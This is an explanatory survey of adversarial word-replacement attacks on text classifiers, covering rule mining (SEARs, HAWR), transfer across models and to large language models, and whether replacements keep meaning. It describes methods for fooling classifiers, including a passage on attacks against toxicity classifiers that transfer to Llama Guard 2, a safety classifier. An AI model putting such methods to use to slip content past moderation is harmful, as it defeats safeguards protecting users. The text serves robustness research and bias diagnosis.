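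In the last step, a person looks at each selected rule alongside examples of its effect and keeps or rejects it. For What NOUN → Which NOUN, the person reads pairs such as "What kind of floor is it?" and "Which kind of floor is it?" and decides whether they mean the same thing.

### Rules found in film reviews and photograph questions

The percentages here are shares of all correct predictions that became wrong after the program applied the rule.

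| Task | Rule | Flips | Example after replacement | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | movie → film | 2% | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | negative to positive |
| Film reviews | film → movie | 1% | Excellent movie. | positive to negative |
| Film reviews | is → was | 4% | Ray Charles was legendary. | positive to negative |
| Film reviews | this → that | 1% | Now that is a movie I really dislike. | negative to positive |
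| Photograph questions | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% | Which kind of floor is it? | wood to marble |
| Photograph questions | WP VBZ → WP's | 3.3% | Who's holding the baby? | woman to man |
| Photograph questions | color → colour | 2.2% | What colour is the tray? | pink to green |

VBZ is the tag for verbs in the third person singular, such as "is" and "has".

"Movie" and "film" are the clearest candidates for a shortcut. They mean nearly the same thing, yet in all the published examples "film" pushes the prediction towards positive and "movie" towards negative. The exchange works in both directions, so it also allows a reversal test. The rates of 1% and 2% may understate how widely the classifier relies on the two words. The classifier, fastText, averages learned vectors for the words and word pairs in a text and computes the label from the average, so "film" can shift the score in every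 review that contains it, even where the label stays the same.

The rule with the most flips, is → was, is harder to interpret. "Ray Charles was legendary" is still praise, but the change of tense slightly alters the meaning. The classifier was trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, while the flips came from sentences in IMDB reviews, so anyone tracing these rules to their source should count words in the Rotten Tomatoes data.

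Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the color → colour flips probably come from an American bias in data collection. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. The questions come from the Visual7W dataset, which Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) describe as part of a larger collection, Visual Genome. According to *Visual Genome* (2016), 93.02% of the crowd workers for that collection contributed from the United States. A direct test would start by counting how often each spelling occurs in the training questions.

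Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, made this kind of count for language models' training text, using 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. In six large collections, the American share for spelling pairs ranged from 73% to 87%. The photograph model learned from different data, so this doesn't settle the question about "colour". If "colour" is very rare in Visual7W, the model may never have learned what it means. That would be a gap in the dataset rather than a spurious correlation, since a word that hardly occurs can't be associated with any particular answer.

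There is better evidence on where the "which" rule comes from. Zhu and colleagues used "which" only for questions that the model answers by pointing to a region of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their model only on questions with written answers, which begin with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". But the absence of "which" from the training data may not explain all of the 3.9% of correct answers that the rule flips. The same rule flips about 1% of correct answers from the reading-comprehension model, which was trained on different data, so some of the effect may be general sensitivity to rewording.

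A rule's flip rate, like a count of single flips, is hard to interpret without knowing how many texts the rule applies to. Nie (2019) makes this objection in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group post about the method, using the rule color → colour, which flips the answers to 2.2% of all questions. If only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", the rule succeeds every time it applies, which would suggest that the model can't process the word at all. If 22% contain it, the rule succeeds one time in ten, which would suggest that the spelling matters only when the answer is already uncertain.

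### Can experts find the same rules by hand?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether people could find single flips as well as their program could. They gave crowd workers 100 texts per task that the model had predicted correctly, and allowed ten attempts at each, with immediate feedback. For questions about photographs, the workers found an equivalent rewording that flipped the prediction for 34% of texts, and the program found one for 36%. For film reviews, the figures were 25% and 26%. When other workers picked the best of the program's five top-scoring suggestions, success rose to 45% for the questions and 33% for the reviews.

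The workers' rewordings were much larger, changing an average of 18 characters per question and 43 per review, compared with 6 and 9 for the program. For example, "Where is the blue van?" became "What is the blue van's location?". This kind of change is a legitimate test of the model, but it would be hard to turn into a rule because several things differ at once.

The main study had 26 participants, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They wrote their own search-and-replace rules, immediately saw how many errors each rule caused, and submitted up to ten rules per task. They then judged 20 SEARs for each task and accepted those they thought preserved meaning. Only the first ten accepted rules counted.

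| | Photograph questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the SEARs they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| SEARs accepted, out of 20 | 8.69 | 17.32 |

The accepted SEARs caused three to five times as many errors as the handwritten rules. Experts can tell whether two sentences mean the same, but they have to guess where the model is weak, while the program can try everything. Adding the handwritten rules to the SEARs still raised the total by about 1.5 percentage points in each task, so the SEARs had missed roughly half of what the experts found. The comparison of minutes somewhat favours the automatic method, since it leaves out the time the computer needed to generate and test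 the paraphrases.

### What the acceptance rates imply

The experts accepted 87% of the rules for film reviews but only 43% of those for photograph questions, even though all the rules had passed the same 90% filter with the same threshold. A filter that works well on one task can evidently let through mostly bad rules on another, so a flip count means little until someone has checked a sample of the rules for that task.

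One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", turning "What is on?" into "What is in?". Another deleted "on" after a verb, producing "What are the planes parked?". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that their score doesn't penalise changed prepositions enough and favours common words. A preposition can decide which object a question about a photograph refers to, but it rarely affects the sentiment of a film review.

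The experts may have rejected some rules because they were hard to judge. The rules for photograph questions contained more part-of-speech tags, and it is harder to imagine everything that "VERB on" might match than to compare "movie" with "film". The experts may also have been stricter than the filter, which allows one broken sentence in ten.

That tolerance is risky because the useful rules flip only 1% to 4% of the predictions. Suppose a rule applies to every text, changes the meaning of 8% of them and flips the predictions for 4%. All the flips could then come from texts whose meaning changed, where a new prediction may be correct. The selection step checks each flip separately, but it uses the same score S, so a change with a wrongly high score passes both checks. People who vet a rule should read the texts whose predictions flipped rather than a random sample of its output.

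Experts who accept a rule are also judging only whether it preserves meaning, and people can be lenient about that. At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted is → was and this → that. Only four rules for photograph questions reached that level of acceptance, compared with 16 for film reviews, and Ribeiro and colleagues used these 20 rules to retrain the models. The two counts measure agreement imperfectly, because the program recalculated the list after every rejection and the experts didn't all see the same rules.

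Newer filters use other measures of meaning. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use an inference model to check whether each version of a text entails the other, and take the lower of the two probabilities. A separate check rejects unnatural wording. Human annotators judged that most variants that passed had kept their label. But in one of the paper's illustrations, changing "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" scores 0.65, not far below the 0.74 for changing "superb" to "good". A person would still need to reject a rule built on the first change.

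### Adjective rules without vetting

Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, built rules more simply. They trained a convolutional network, which detects short word sequences, to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews of electronics. They used gradients to find adjectives that increased the network's errors, then had a program substitute these for other adjectives before nouns. A replacement had to have the same polarity as the original (for example, both favourable), a cosine similarity to it above 0.45 and a probability above 0.001 according to BERT. In "additional sound", these conditions allowed "extra" as a replacement but excluded "many", "full" and "total".

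They then turned successful replacements into rules for any noun:

- good [noun] → fantastic [noun]
- nice [noun] → good [noun]
- first [noun] → second [noun]
- small [noun] → tiny [noun]
- smooth [noun] → soft [noun]

Such rules lowered the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 87.4% with one replacement per review, and to 85.7% with three. The rules also worked on two models not used in the search. With three replacements, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 84.9% for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order, and from 93% to 88.4% for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT.

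These losses are similar in size to the effects of SEARs but are weaker evidence about the training data. Singh and colleagues report no vetting by people and no separate results for each rule, and some rules clearly change the meaning. "The second unit failed" suggests that a replacement broke as well, which is a more serious complaint than "The first unit failed". All three filters can miss this change because ordinal numbers have no polarity, occur in similar contexts, and sound natural before "unit".

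The rule good → fantastic has the same weakness as the "terrific" example from *HotFlip*, since "fantastic" is praise. In one negative review, the rule changed "good reception is difficult" to "fantastic reception is difficult", and the probability of a negative label fell from 0.56 to 0.33. The rule movie → film is better evidence of an accidental pattern because neither word expresses an opinion.

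### General rules and narrow rules

A more general rule applies to more texts but is also more likely to break some of them. What → Which breaks many questions, while What color → Which color is nearly always safe but doesn't apply to questions about floors or road signs. What NOUN → Which NOUN lies between them. The NOUN tag is useful because nearly any noun can follow "which". In WP color → Which color, the WP tag adds nothing, because the other words it matches, such as "who", don't come before "color" in normal questions.

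Tags can also cover cases that the person vetting the rule never sees. WP VBZ → WP's is sensible for "Who is holding the baby?" and "What has been cut?", but it would also turn "Who owns the dog?" into "Who's the dog?", because "owns" has the same tag as "is". The rule can still pass a 90% filter if most questions use "is" or "has", and at least 20 of the experts accepted it. Splitting it into one rule for "is" and one for "has" would avoid the problem but make the list longer.

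Some test programs use much more general rules, such as "replacing a noun with a synonym should not change the answer". Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three large language models. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. The researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to change text without changing the correct answer, and using a language model to make the changes didn't solve this.

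For diagnosis, it makes sense to start with the general rule and narrow it only where it fails. If What → Which breaks every question in which a verb follows, requiring a NOUN after "What" excludes those questions and keeps the rest. Grouping the remaining flips by noun then helps locate the fault. If nearly all of them involve "color", a rule limited to "color" describes the fault more accurately. If they are spread over "kind", "type" and "color", the problem is probably "which" itself.

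## Deriving rules from many models at once

Ribeiro and colleagues found their film-review rules on a single classifier, so a rule such as movie → film could describe a quirk of fastText rather than a pattern in the reviews. Yuan and colleagues tried to filter out such quirks by looking for replacements that fool many models at once. If a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT all change their predictions when "keep" becomes "preserve", the cause is more likely to be something they share than something only one of them has, such as BERT's pretraining. The most obvious candidate is the training data.

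Yuan and colleagues attribute these widely shared errors to bias in the training set and defects in the way models learn. Only the first is a fault in the dataset, so whether shared errors are evidence of dataset bias depends on what else the models had in common.

### Sixty-three models and two datasets

A flip *transfers* if a replacement that a program found on one model also flips another model's prediction. Yuan and colleagues measured transfer between 63 models on two datasets, MR and AG News. MR contains short film reviews labeled positive or negative, and Jin and colleagues had also used it in their attacks. AG News contains news items on four topics: world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology.

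The models differ in four properties. Each could cause flips that have nothing to do with the labels in the training data.

| Property | What varies | How it could cause a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | LSTMs, convolutional networks, and pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa | A convolutional network reacts to short word sequences, so a replacement may break a sequence it knows |
| Tokenisation | The units the model reads, such as whole words, word pieces or characters | A word-level model may not have the new word in its vocabulary |
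| Word vectors | Whether the model starts from pretrained vectors | The vectors may place the new word near unrelated words |
| Capacity | The size of the model | A small model may handle rare words badly |

To measure transfer, Yuan and colleagues attacked one model, collected the altered texts it misclassified, and ran another model on them. The transfer rate is the share of these texts that the second model also misclassified. They also tested transfer to a model with the same design and training data as the first, but trained separately.

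Transfer rates varied widely in one set of results, where every model was trained on AG News and the source was a convolutional network that reads whole words. The flips transferred to the retrained copy 67% of the time, to a convolutional network that reads characters 22% of the time, and to BERT 12% of the time.

The 67% is a useful ceiling for how often flips transfer between models. A third of the flips failed on a model with the same design and training data, so they probably depended on chance details of one training run, such as the network's random starting values. Flips found on a single model are likely to include some like these, and retraining the model a few times is a simple way to detect them.

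The drop from 67% to 22% is harder to explain by data alone. Both networks learned from the same articles, but most of the flips disappeared when the input was characters instead of words. Across the study, tokenisation affected transfer more than the other properties did.

### Searching for a small ensemble

An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. A replacement that fools an ensemble is less likely to depend on one model's quirks. But an ensemble of all 63 models would need 63 runs for each altered text, and models of nearly the same design would add little. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for small ensembles for which the replacements that fool the ensemble also fool as many other models as possible.

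There are 67,945,521 ways to choose six models from 63, too many to attack one by one, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search them. Alzantot and colleagues used the same kind of search on versions of a text, but here each member of the population is a candidate ensemble. The algorithm scores each candidate on how well its flips should transfer, favours the fitter ones when it picks pairs, and mixes the models of each pair into a new candidate. Random changes bring in models that neither parent had.

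The best ensemble may include a model with a lower individual transfer rate if it covers targets the other models miss. In an invented example, half the targets split text into whole words and half into word pieces. Flips from models A and B each transfer to the word-level targets at 60% and to the others at 10%, for an average of 35%. Flips from model C transfer at 10% and 50%, for an average of 30%. Pairing A with C covers both groups, while pairing A with B covers only the word-level targets, even though B has a higher average than C.

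Every six-model ensemble that the search selected includes RoBERTa. This fits the invented example, where the word-level network's flips rarely worked on BERT. An ensemble probably needs at least one pretrained model to find replacements that work on BERT.

### Mining the rules

The method for deriving rules from an ensemble goes by the name HAWR, for highly transferable adversarial word replacement. It uses *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to each label before converting them into probabilities. The procedure has these steps:

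1. Start with a set of labelled texts, a synonym list and the chosen ensemble.
2. Take the next text x, note its correct label y and compute the ensemble's logits.
3. Take the next word w in the text and look up its synonyms.
4. For each synonym v, put v in place of w and compute the logits again.
5. Record how far the replacement moved the logits away from y, under the entry for label y and rule w → v. Then restore w.
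6. Repeat until every word in every text has had its turn.
7. Average the values under each entry. This average is the *salience* of the rule for texts with label y.
8. Sort the rules by salience, so that the most damaging replacements for each label come first.

With two labels, the value recorded in step 5 is

d(x, x′) = [z_y(x) − z_y(x′)] + [z_o(x′) − z_o(x)]

where x′ is the altered text, z_y is the logit of the correct label and z_o is the logit of the other one. The first bracket is the fall in the correct label's score, and the second is the rise in the wrong label's score. Their sum is the amount by which the correct label's lead shrinks.

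The next table works through one rule with invented logits for two positive reviews.

| | Positive logit | Negative logit | Fall in positive | Rise in negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 3.0 → 1.5 | −2.0 → −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Review 2 | 2.0 → 1.6 | −1.0 → −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The salience is the mean of 3.0 and 0.6, which is 1.8. The classifier still predicts positive for both reviews, since the positive label's lead fell only from 5.0 to 2.0 in the first and from 3.0 to 2.4 in the second. A rule can therefore have a high salience without ever flipping a label by itself.

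The average also hides that the rule affected the first review five times as much as the second. The word may have a different meaning in each review, or the replacement may break a phrase in the first. With only two reviews, one unusual text can decide the result. A diagnostic log should record the number of texts behind each average and the separate values for each model, since one model could account for most of the change.

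Logits measure the effect of a replacement more consistently than probabilities do. In the first review, the probability of the positive label falls only from 99.3% to 88.1%. If the lead had started at 1.0 instead of 5.0, the same fall of 3.0 would have lowered the probability from 73.1% to 11.9%. A measure based on probabilities would make the rule look weak in one text and strong in the other, although the replacement moved the scores by the same amount. HAWR can therefore use texts that the models classify very confidently, where a search for single flips would find nothing.

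To attack a new text, a program looks up the rules for the text's label and applies the ones with the highest salience. It may change up to 30% of the words. It doesn't run the target model while choosing replacements, because it did all the measuring beforehand on the ensemble.

### Success without querying the target

Yuan and colleagues compared HAWR with PWWS, which tests every candidate replacement on the model it attacks.

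| | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| HAWR, all models | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| PWWS, all models | 69.1% | 92.0% |
| HAWR, BERT family | 33.0% | 58.3% |

On AG News, a fixed list of rules did as well as an attack that tailors its replacements to each text and model. One list couldn't work on so many texts unless much of what makes these models fail were the same from text to text.

The average over all models includes the six that supplied the rules, but this makes little difference. Even if HAWR had fooled those six on every text, the average for the other 57 would still be 65.7% on AG News and 86.4% on MR. The genetic search also chose the ensembles for how well they transferred within the same 63 models, so performance on a model of a new design could be lower.

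The results for the BERT family suggest that it could be much lower. On AG News, HAWR fooled these models less than half as often as it fooled models on average, even though one of them, RoBERTa, helped supply the rules. The high overall averages come mostly from older kinds of network. If LSTMs and convolutional networks share a pattern that BERT mostly doesn't, the pattern may still come from the data, since pretraining could help a model ignore it. But it may equally come from weaknesses that simpler networks have on any dataset.

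Yuan and colleagues also compared HAWR with TextFooler on SNLI. None of the three inference models they attacked had been used to derive the rules, so this was a cleaner test than an average that includes the source models. The results may not apply to reviews and news, though, since Jin and colleagues found that altered texts transfer more often between entailment models than between text classifiers.

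These success rates don't show that any individual rule works, because several words can be replaced in the same text. A limit of 30% allows six replacements in a film review of 20 words and twelve in a news item of 40 words. If the effects add up, three replacements with a salience of 1.8 each shrink the correct label's lead by 5.4, enough to flip the first review in the worked example. A list could therefore reach a high success rate even if none of its rules caused a flip alone, and a few strong rules could make up for many useless ones. The "Chairman Bush" article has the same weakness, because it contained two replacements and either could have been responsible.

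For diagnosis, the rates in the table are therefore less useful than a count of flipped predictions for each rule, with only that rule's word changed. In this kind of test, the SEARs of Ribeiro and colleagues each flipped between 1% and 4% of correct predictions. These rates are far below 87.7%, but each can be attributed to a single rule.

### What the models share besides data

The first problem with the argument that shared errors come from shared data is the effect of tokenisation, which likely arises from how models handle uncommon words. A word-level model may have no entry for "preserve", or may have learned its vector from a handful of articles. A character-level model builds a representation from the letters, and BERT can split an unfamiliar word into pieces that are in its vocabulary. Two word-level models may then fail on the same replacement because neither has a good representation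 of the new word. The training data contributes to these failures because it determines which words are rare, but the cause is a gap in the data rather than a spurious correlation.

The replacements for all 63 models also came from the same synonym list. If the list includes a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, many models may rightly change their predictions because the replacement changed the meaning of the text. Agreement between models therefore can't reveal faults in the list.

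Some of the models also started from the same pretrained word vectors, which were learned from other text. If those vectors place "preserve" near words about conservation, for example, several classifiers could make the same error because of that text. Counting labels in AG News would then not reveal the cause, however many models made the mistake.

A more basic problem is that transfer measures only whether models behave alike. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows, for a simple mathematical model, that if two networks compute the same function, any input change that fools one also fools the other, even if their internal representations are completely different. The networks may compute the same function because they learned the same shortcut or because they both learned the task, and the result doesn't show which.

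Competent models also agree about replacements that change the correct label. Replacing "good" with "bad", for example, would transfer almost perfectly between models and get a very high salience. Searching for widely shared flips removes the quirks of single models, but it also favours replacements that alter the meaning. Wide transfer therefore doesn't confirm a rule, and it makes a separate check of the meaning more necessary.

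### Varying the training data

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of transfer, one between models with the same architecture but different data and one between models with different architectures. Yuan and colleagues varied the architecture and kept the dataset the same. This can show which architectural differences reduce transfer. Measuring the effect of the data requires varying the data and keeping the architecture fixed.

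*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) includes a small comparison of this kind. It used triggers, short phrases that a program adds to a text, rather than word replacements. Triggers from an LSTM trained on SST, a dataset of film-review sentences, lowered BERT's accuracy on the same dataset by 14 to 51 percentage points. They also lowered the accuracy of a second LSTM, trained on IMDB reviews, by 18 to 34 points, so transfer doesn't require the same dataset. However, both datasets consist of film reviews, so the two LSTMs may have learned the same habits of reviewers or the same legitimate signs of sentiment.

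Some evidence suggests that patterns in the data can make separately trained models fail in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied toy networks that must store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. It trained pairs of networks from different random starts and varied how the features in the data were correlated. Attacks on one network also worked on the other 98% of the time when correlations spanned all the features, 33% when they existed only within pairs of features, and 5% when there were none.

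The paper's explanation is that correlations lead different training runs to arrange features in the same way, which gives the networks the same weaknesses. This supports the claim that the training data can cause attacks to transfer between models. The experiment also shows that two models with the same design and the same kind of data can have almost no weaknesses in common. Its correlations are between input features, whereas a spurious correlation links a feature to a label, so the result only indirectly supports inferring dataset bias from word replacements that flip the predictions of several models.

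The most careful comparison comes from work on images. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six designs, two kinds of pretraining and five selections of training data, one of which contained all the others. This let them compare pairs of detectors that matched in every measured respect except one. To find the effect of training data, for example, they held the design and pretraining of both detectors fixed and measured how much more often an attack transferred when the two had also learned from the same kind of manipulated image.

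The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rises when the two detectors share each property. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks on image models. The other attack, CW-EOT, looks for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
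| Broad family of design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Shared training data increased transfer under both attacks, which supports Yuan and colleagues' premise. But it had a smaller effect than shared pretraining in both cases, and under AutoAttack its effect was about a seventh that of a shared design. The choice of attack evidently affects how much a transferred error reveals about the data. HAWR may resemble the attack that looks for changes that survive small variations, because it averages over many texts and several models, but this is only an analogy.

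Two features of the study limit its precision. All the selections came from one collection, FaceForensics++, so even detectors trained on "different" data had something in common. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much two runs of the same detector differ. Yuan and colleagues' retrained copies suggest that this difference can be large for text.

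### Transfer to large language models

Another way to vary the data is to test the rules on language models that never trained on the dataset's labels. If HAWR's rules exploit accidental patterns in AG News, they should work well on classifiers trained on AG News and poorly on other models.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, reran HAWR as a baseline for their own attack. They derived it from an ensemble of four models, lowered the limit on changes to 15%, and allowed up to ten altered versions of each text, of which only one had to succeed. HAWR fooled BERT on 22.4% of AG News items and 38.0% of MR reviews. They then used the same four types of model to attack three older language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, on AG News and on Yelp, a set of customer reviews labelled positive or negative.

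| Target | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22.4% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.8% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.6% | 14.5% |

Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT for these tasks, and it classified 93% of the AG News items correctly before the attack. The language models classified only 75% to 82% correctly, which suggests that Liu and colleagues prompted them instead of training them on the dataset.

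On Yelp, the rules worked about 1.9 to 3.5 times as often on BERT as on models that hadn't trained on the labels, as the data explanation predicts. Two commercial sentiment services fit the same pattern. In a test with 100 Yelp reviews, HAWR fooled Alibaba's service on 9.8% and Google's on 18.6%. But we can't attribute the whole gap to the data, because the language models are also far larger than BERT and learned from much more text.

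On AG News, however, HAWR fooled Mistral almost as often as it fooled BERT. Mistral never learned from the AG News labels, so an accidental pattern in them can't explain its errors. Some of the labelled articles may have been in the language models' pretraining text, but a simpler explanation is that many of the replacements alter the topic, sound odd or make a borderline article harder to classify. If so, many of BERT's errors on AG News may have the same cause, and the flips that work on BERT but not on the language models would be the better place to look for dataset bias.

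Liu and colleagues' own attack was much more successful, fooling the language models on 32% to 42% of AG News items and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews. These figures are weak evidence of a shared shortcut, because the published examples change "great" to "whopping" and "engaging" to "implicate", and a human reader might also struggle with the result.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, found less transfer of attacks with toxic comments. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, which contains comments people wrote on Wikipedia, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups. They attacked these classifiers by replacing words or parts of words, then tested the successful texts on Llama Guard 2, a language model that labels content as safe or unsafe. Only 1.8% to 3.1% of the Jigsaw attacks and 8% to 15% of the ToxiGen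 attacks transferred. These low rates don't mean Llama Guard 2 is hard to fool, because attacking it directly with ToxiGen statements succeeded 80.5% of the time.

The transfer rates on Jigsaw are very low partly because Llama Guard 2's definition of "unsafe" differs from Jigsaw's definition of "toxic". Llama Guard 2 has no category for ordinary rudeness and flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments as unsafe, so attacks had few correct answers to change. It does have a category for hate, and 31% to 42% of the attacks transferred on the toxic ToxiGen statements alone. When two models define a label differently, a failure to transfer is weak evidence about their training data.

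### Using transfer to choose rules

Transfer is most useful for deciding which rules to check first. A rule that works on one model but not on retrained copies of it is probably an accident of training and can be checked last. A rule that works on word-level, character-level and word-piece models is a better candidate than one that works on twenty word-level models, because the way models split up text was the difference that affected transfer most in Yuan and colleagues' study.

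A language model that hasn't trained on the dataset can serve as a rough comparison. Suppose replacing "movie" with "film" flips predictions in several classifiers trained on the same reviews. If the language model's answers stay the same, the shortcut more plausibly comes from the reviews. If its answers change too, someone should check whether the replacement changed the meaning of the texts before counting words in the dataset.

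Even if word replacements that fool one model don't fool others, the dataset may still be biased. The network of Geirhos and colleagues told stars from moons by their location, but another network could have learned shape from the same pictures and classified the objects correctly wherever they were moved. Similarly, a word-level classifier may rely on a spurious word that BERT ignores, but the association would still be in the dataset, and other classifiers could learn it.

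## Checking that a replacement keeps the meaning and the label

When a word replacement changes the classifier's prediction, the new prediction is an error only if the original label is still correct for the changed text. If the replacement also changed the correct label, the new prediction may be right. If readers can no longer agree on a label, there is no correct label to compare the prediction with.

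Replacements that flip the prediction are more likely to be invalid than replacements in general. A search keeps whatever changes the prediction, and changing the correct label is a reliable way to do that. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to make a classifier mislabel film reviews by replacing individual words without changing the sentiment. Other people then rated the altered reviews. When the classifier's prediction stayed the same, 90% had kept their sentiment, but when it flipped, only 58% had. For BAE, the attack that takes its candidates from a masked language model, the figures were 97% and 82%.

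### Four separate requirements

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the conditions on an altered text into meaning, grammar, overlap in spelling with the original, and whether readers would suspect a change. Overlap matters mainly for attacks that misspell words. For finding bias and shortcuts, it makes sense to drop that condition and separately require that the correct label stay the same.

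| Requirement | Question for a reader | Replacement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Does the text still make the same statement? | "President Bush" → "Chairman Bush" |
| Same correct label | Does the text still belong in the same category? | "why" → "wherefore", if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English |
| Grammatical | Did the change introduce an error? | "A grating, emaciated flick" → "A grates, lanky flick" |
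| Plausible | Might a person have written this? | "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" |

Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, while "Chairman Bush" changes the meaning but keeps the topic. Mozes and colleagues give a more extreme example of a replacement that changes the meaning but not the correct label. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies" in a review, and the classifier switched to positive. Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. The classifier was wrong, but its error doesn't show that it treats synonyms differently, because "dullest" and "neatest" aren't synonyms.

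To diagnose a bias or shortcut, a replacement must keep the text's correct label, because otherwise a changed prediction may not be an error. It must also keep the meaning, since treating two words differently is evidence of bias only if they should be interchangeable. Grammar and plausibility matter too, because a classifier may fail on a strange sentence just because it resembles nothing in the training data.

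### How many replacements are synonyms?

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News. PWWS replaces words with WordNet synonyms, which can belong to the wrong sense of the word. For example, the right synonym for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" is "commend", but WordNet also lists "urge", for the sense of pushing for something.

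Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of each original word in its sentence, then checked whether the replacement belonged to that sense. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% belonged to that sense, 75.4% belonged to a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different verb tense. In one news item, the replacements changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos" and had a scientist analyse a man's "lineage" instead of his blood.

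The 20.2% figure is a rough estimate of how many replacements keep the meaning. The software can misidentify a word's sense, and some of WordNet's senses are so close that a word from the wrong sense still reads well. A word from the right sense can also sound wrong, as in "I highly commend it". A mismatched sense doesn't always change the label either. The item with "cosmos" and "lineage" was about the poisoning of a Ukrainian presidential candidate, so it still belongs under world news.

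Chiang and Lee analysed the candidate lists from other sources of replacements, not the words that attacks chose from them. They collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
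| Opposites | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee consider most words in the last row unsuitable, but they didn't ask raters to check, and some may be good substitutes that WordNet doesn't list. Even so, these lists are so poor that the quality of the final replacements depends almost entirely on the filters.

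The filters were also weak. Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad candidate, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The threshold scored 0.98 for opposites, 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.43 for other forms of the same word. The last score is worse than guessing because these forms tend to be closer to the original word than its synonyms are.

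Sentence similarity filters did no better. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common words, the average similarity to the original stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, and many attacks set their similarity threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with their antonyms gave almost the same similarity scores as replacing them with synonyms.

They also took 1,039 correct sentences, introduced errors into an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, and ran LanguageTool, a grammar checker, on the results. It reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

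### What stricter filters leave behind

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues propose a minimum average of 4, which means that people agree on average. Earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because they differ in only one word, even if that word reverses the meaning.

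They then made TextFooler stricter by using human ratings to raise the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and by adding the grammar checker LanguageTool.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original filters | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, strict filters | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Attack success, original filters | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
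| Attack success, strict filters | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Under the strict filters, TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Most of its original success evidently came from replacements that these filters reject, though not all of those were necessarily bad. The word threshold caused most of the drop, since removing only that threshold raised success to between 53% and 87%. It also rejects good synonyms while letting through other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee found that many of the surviving replacements were ungrammatical changes of verb form.

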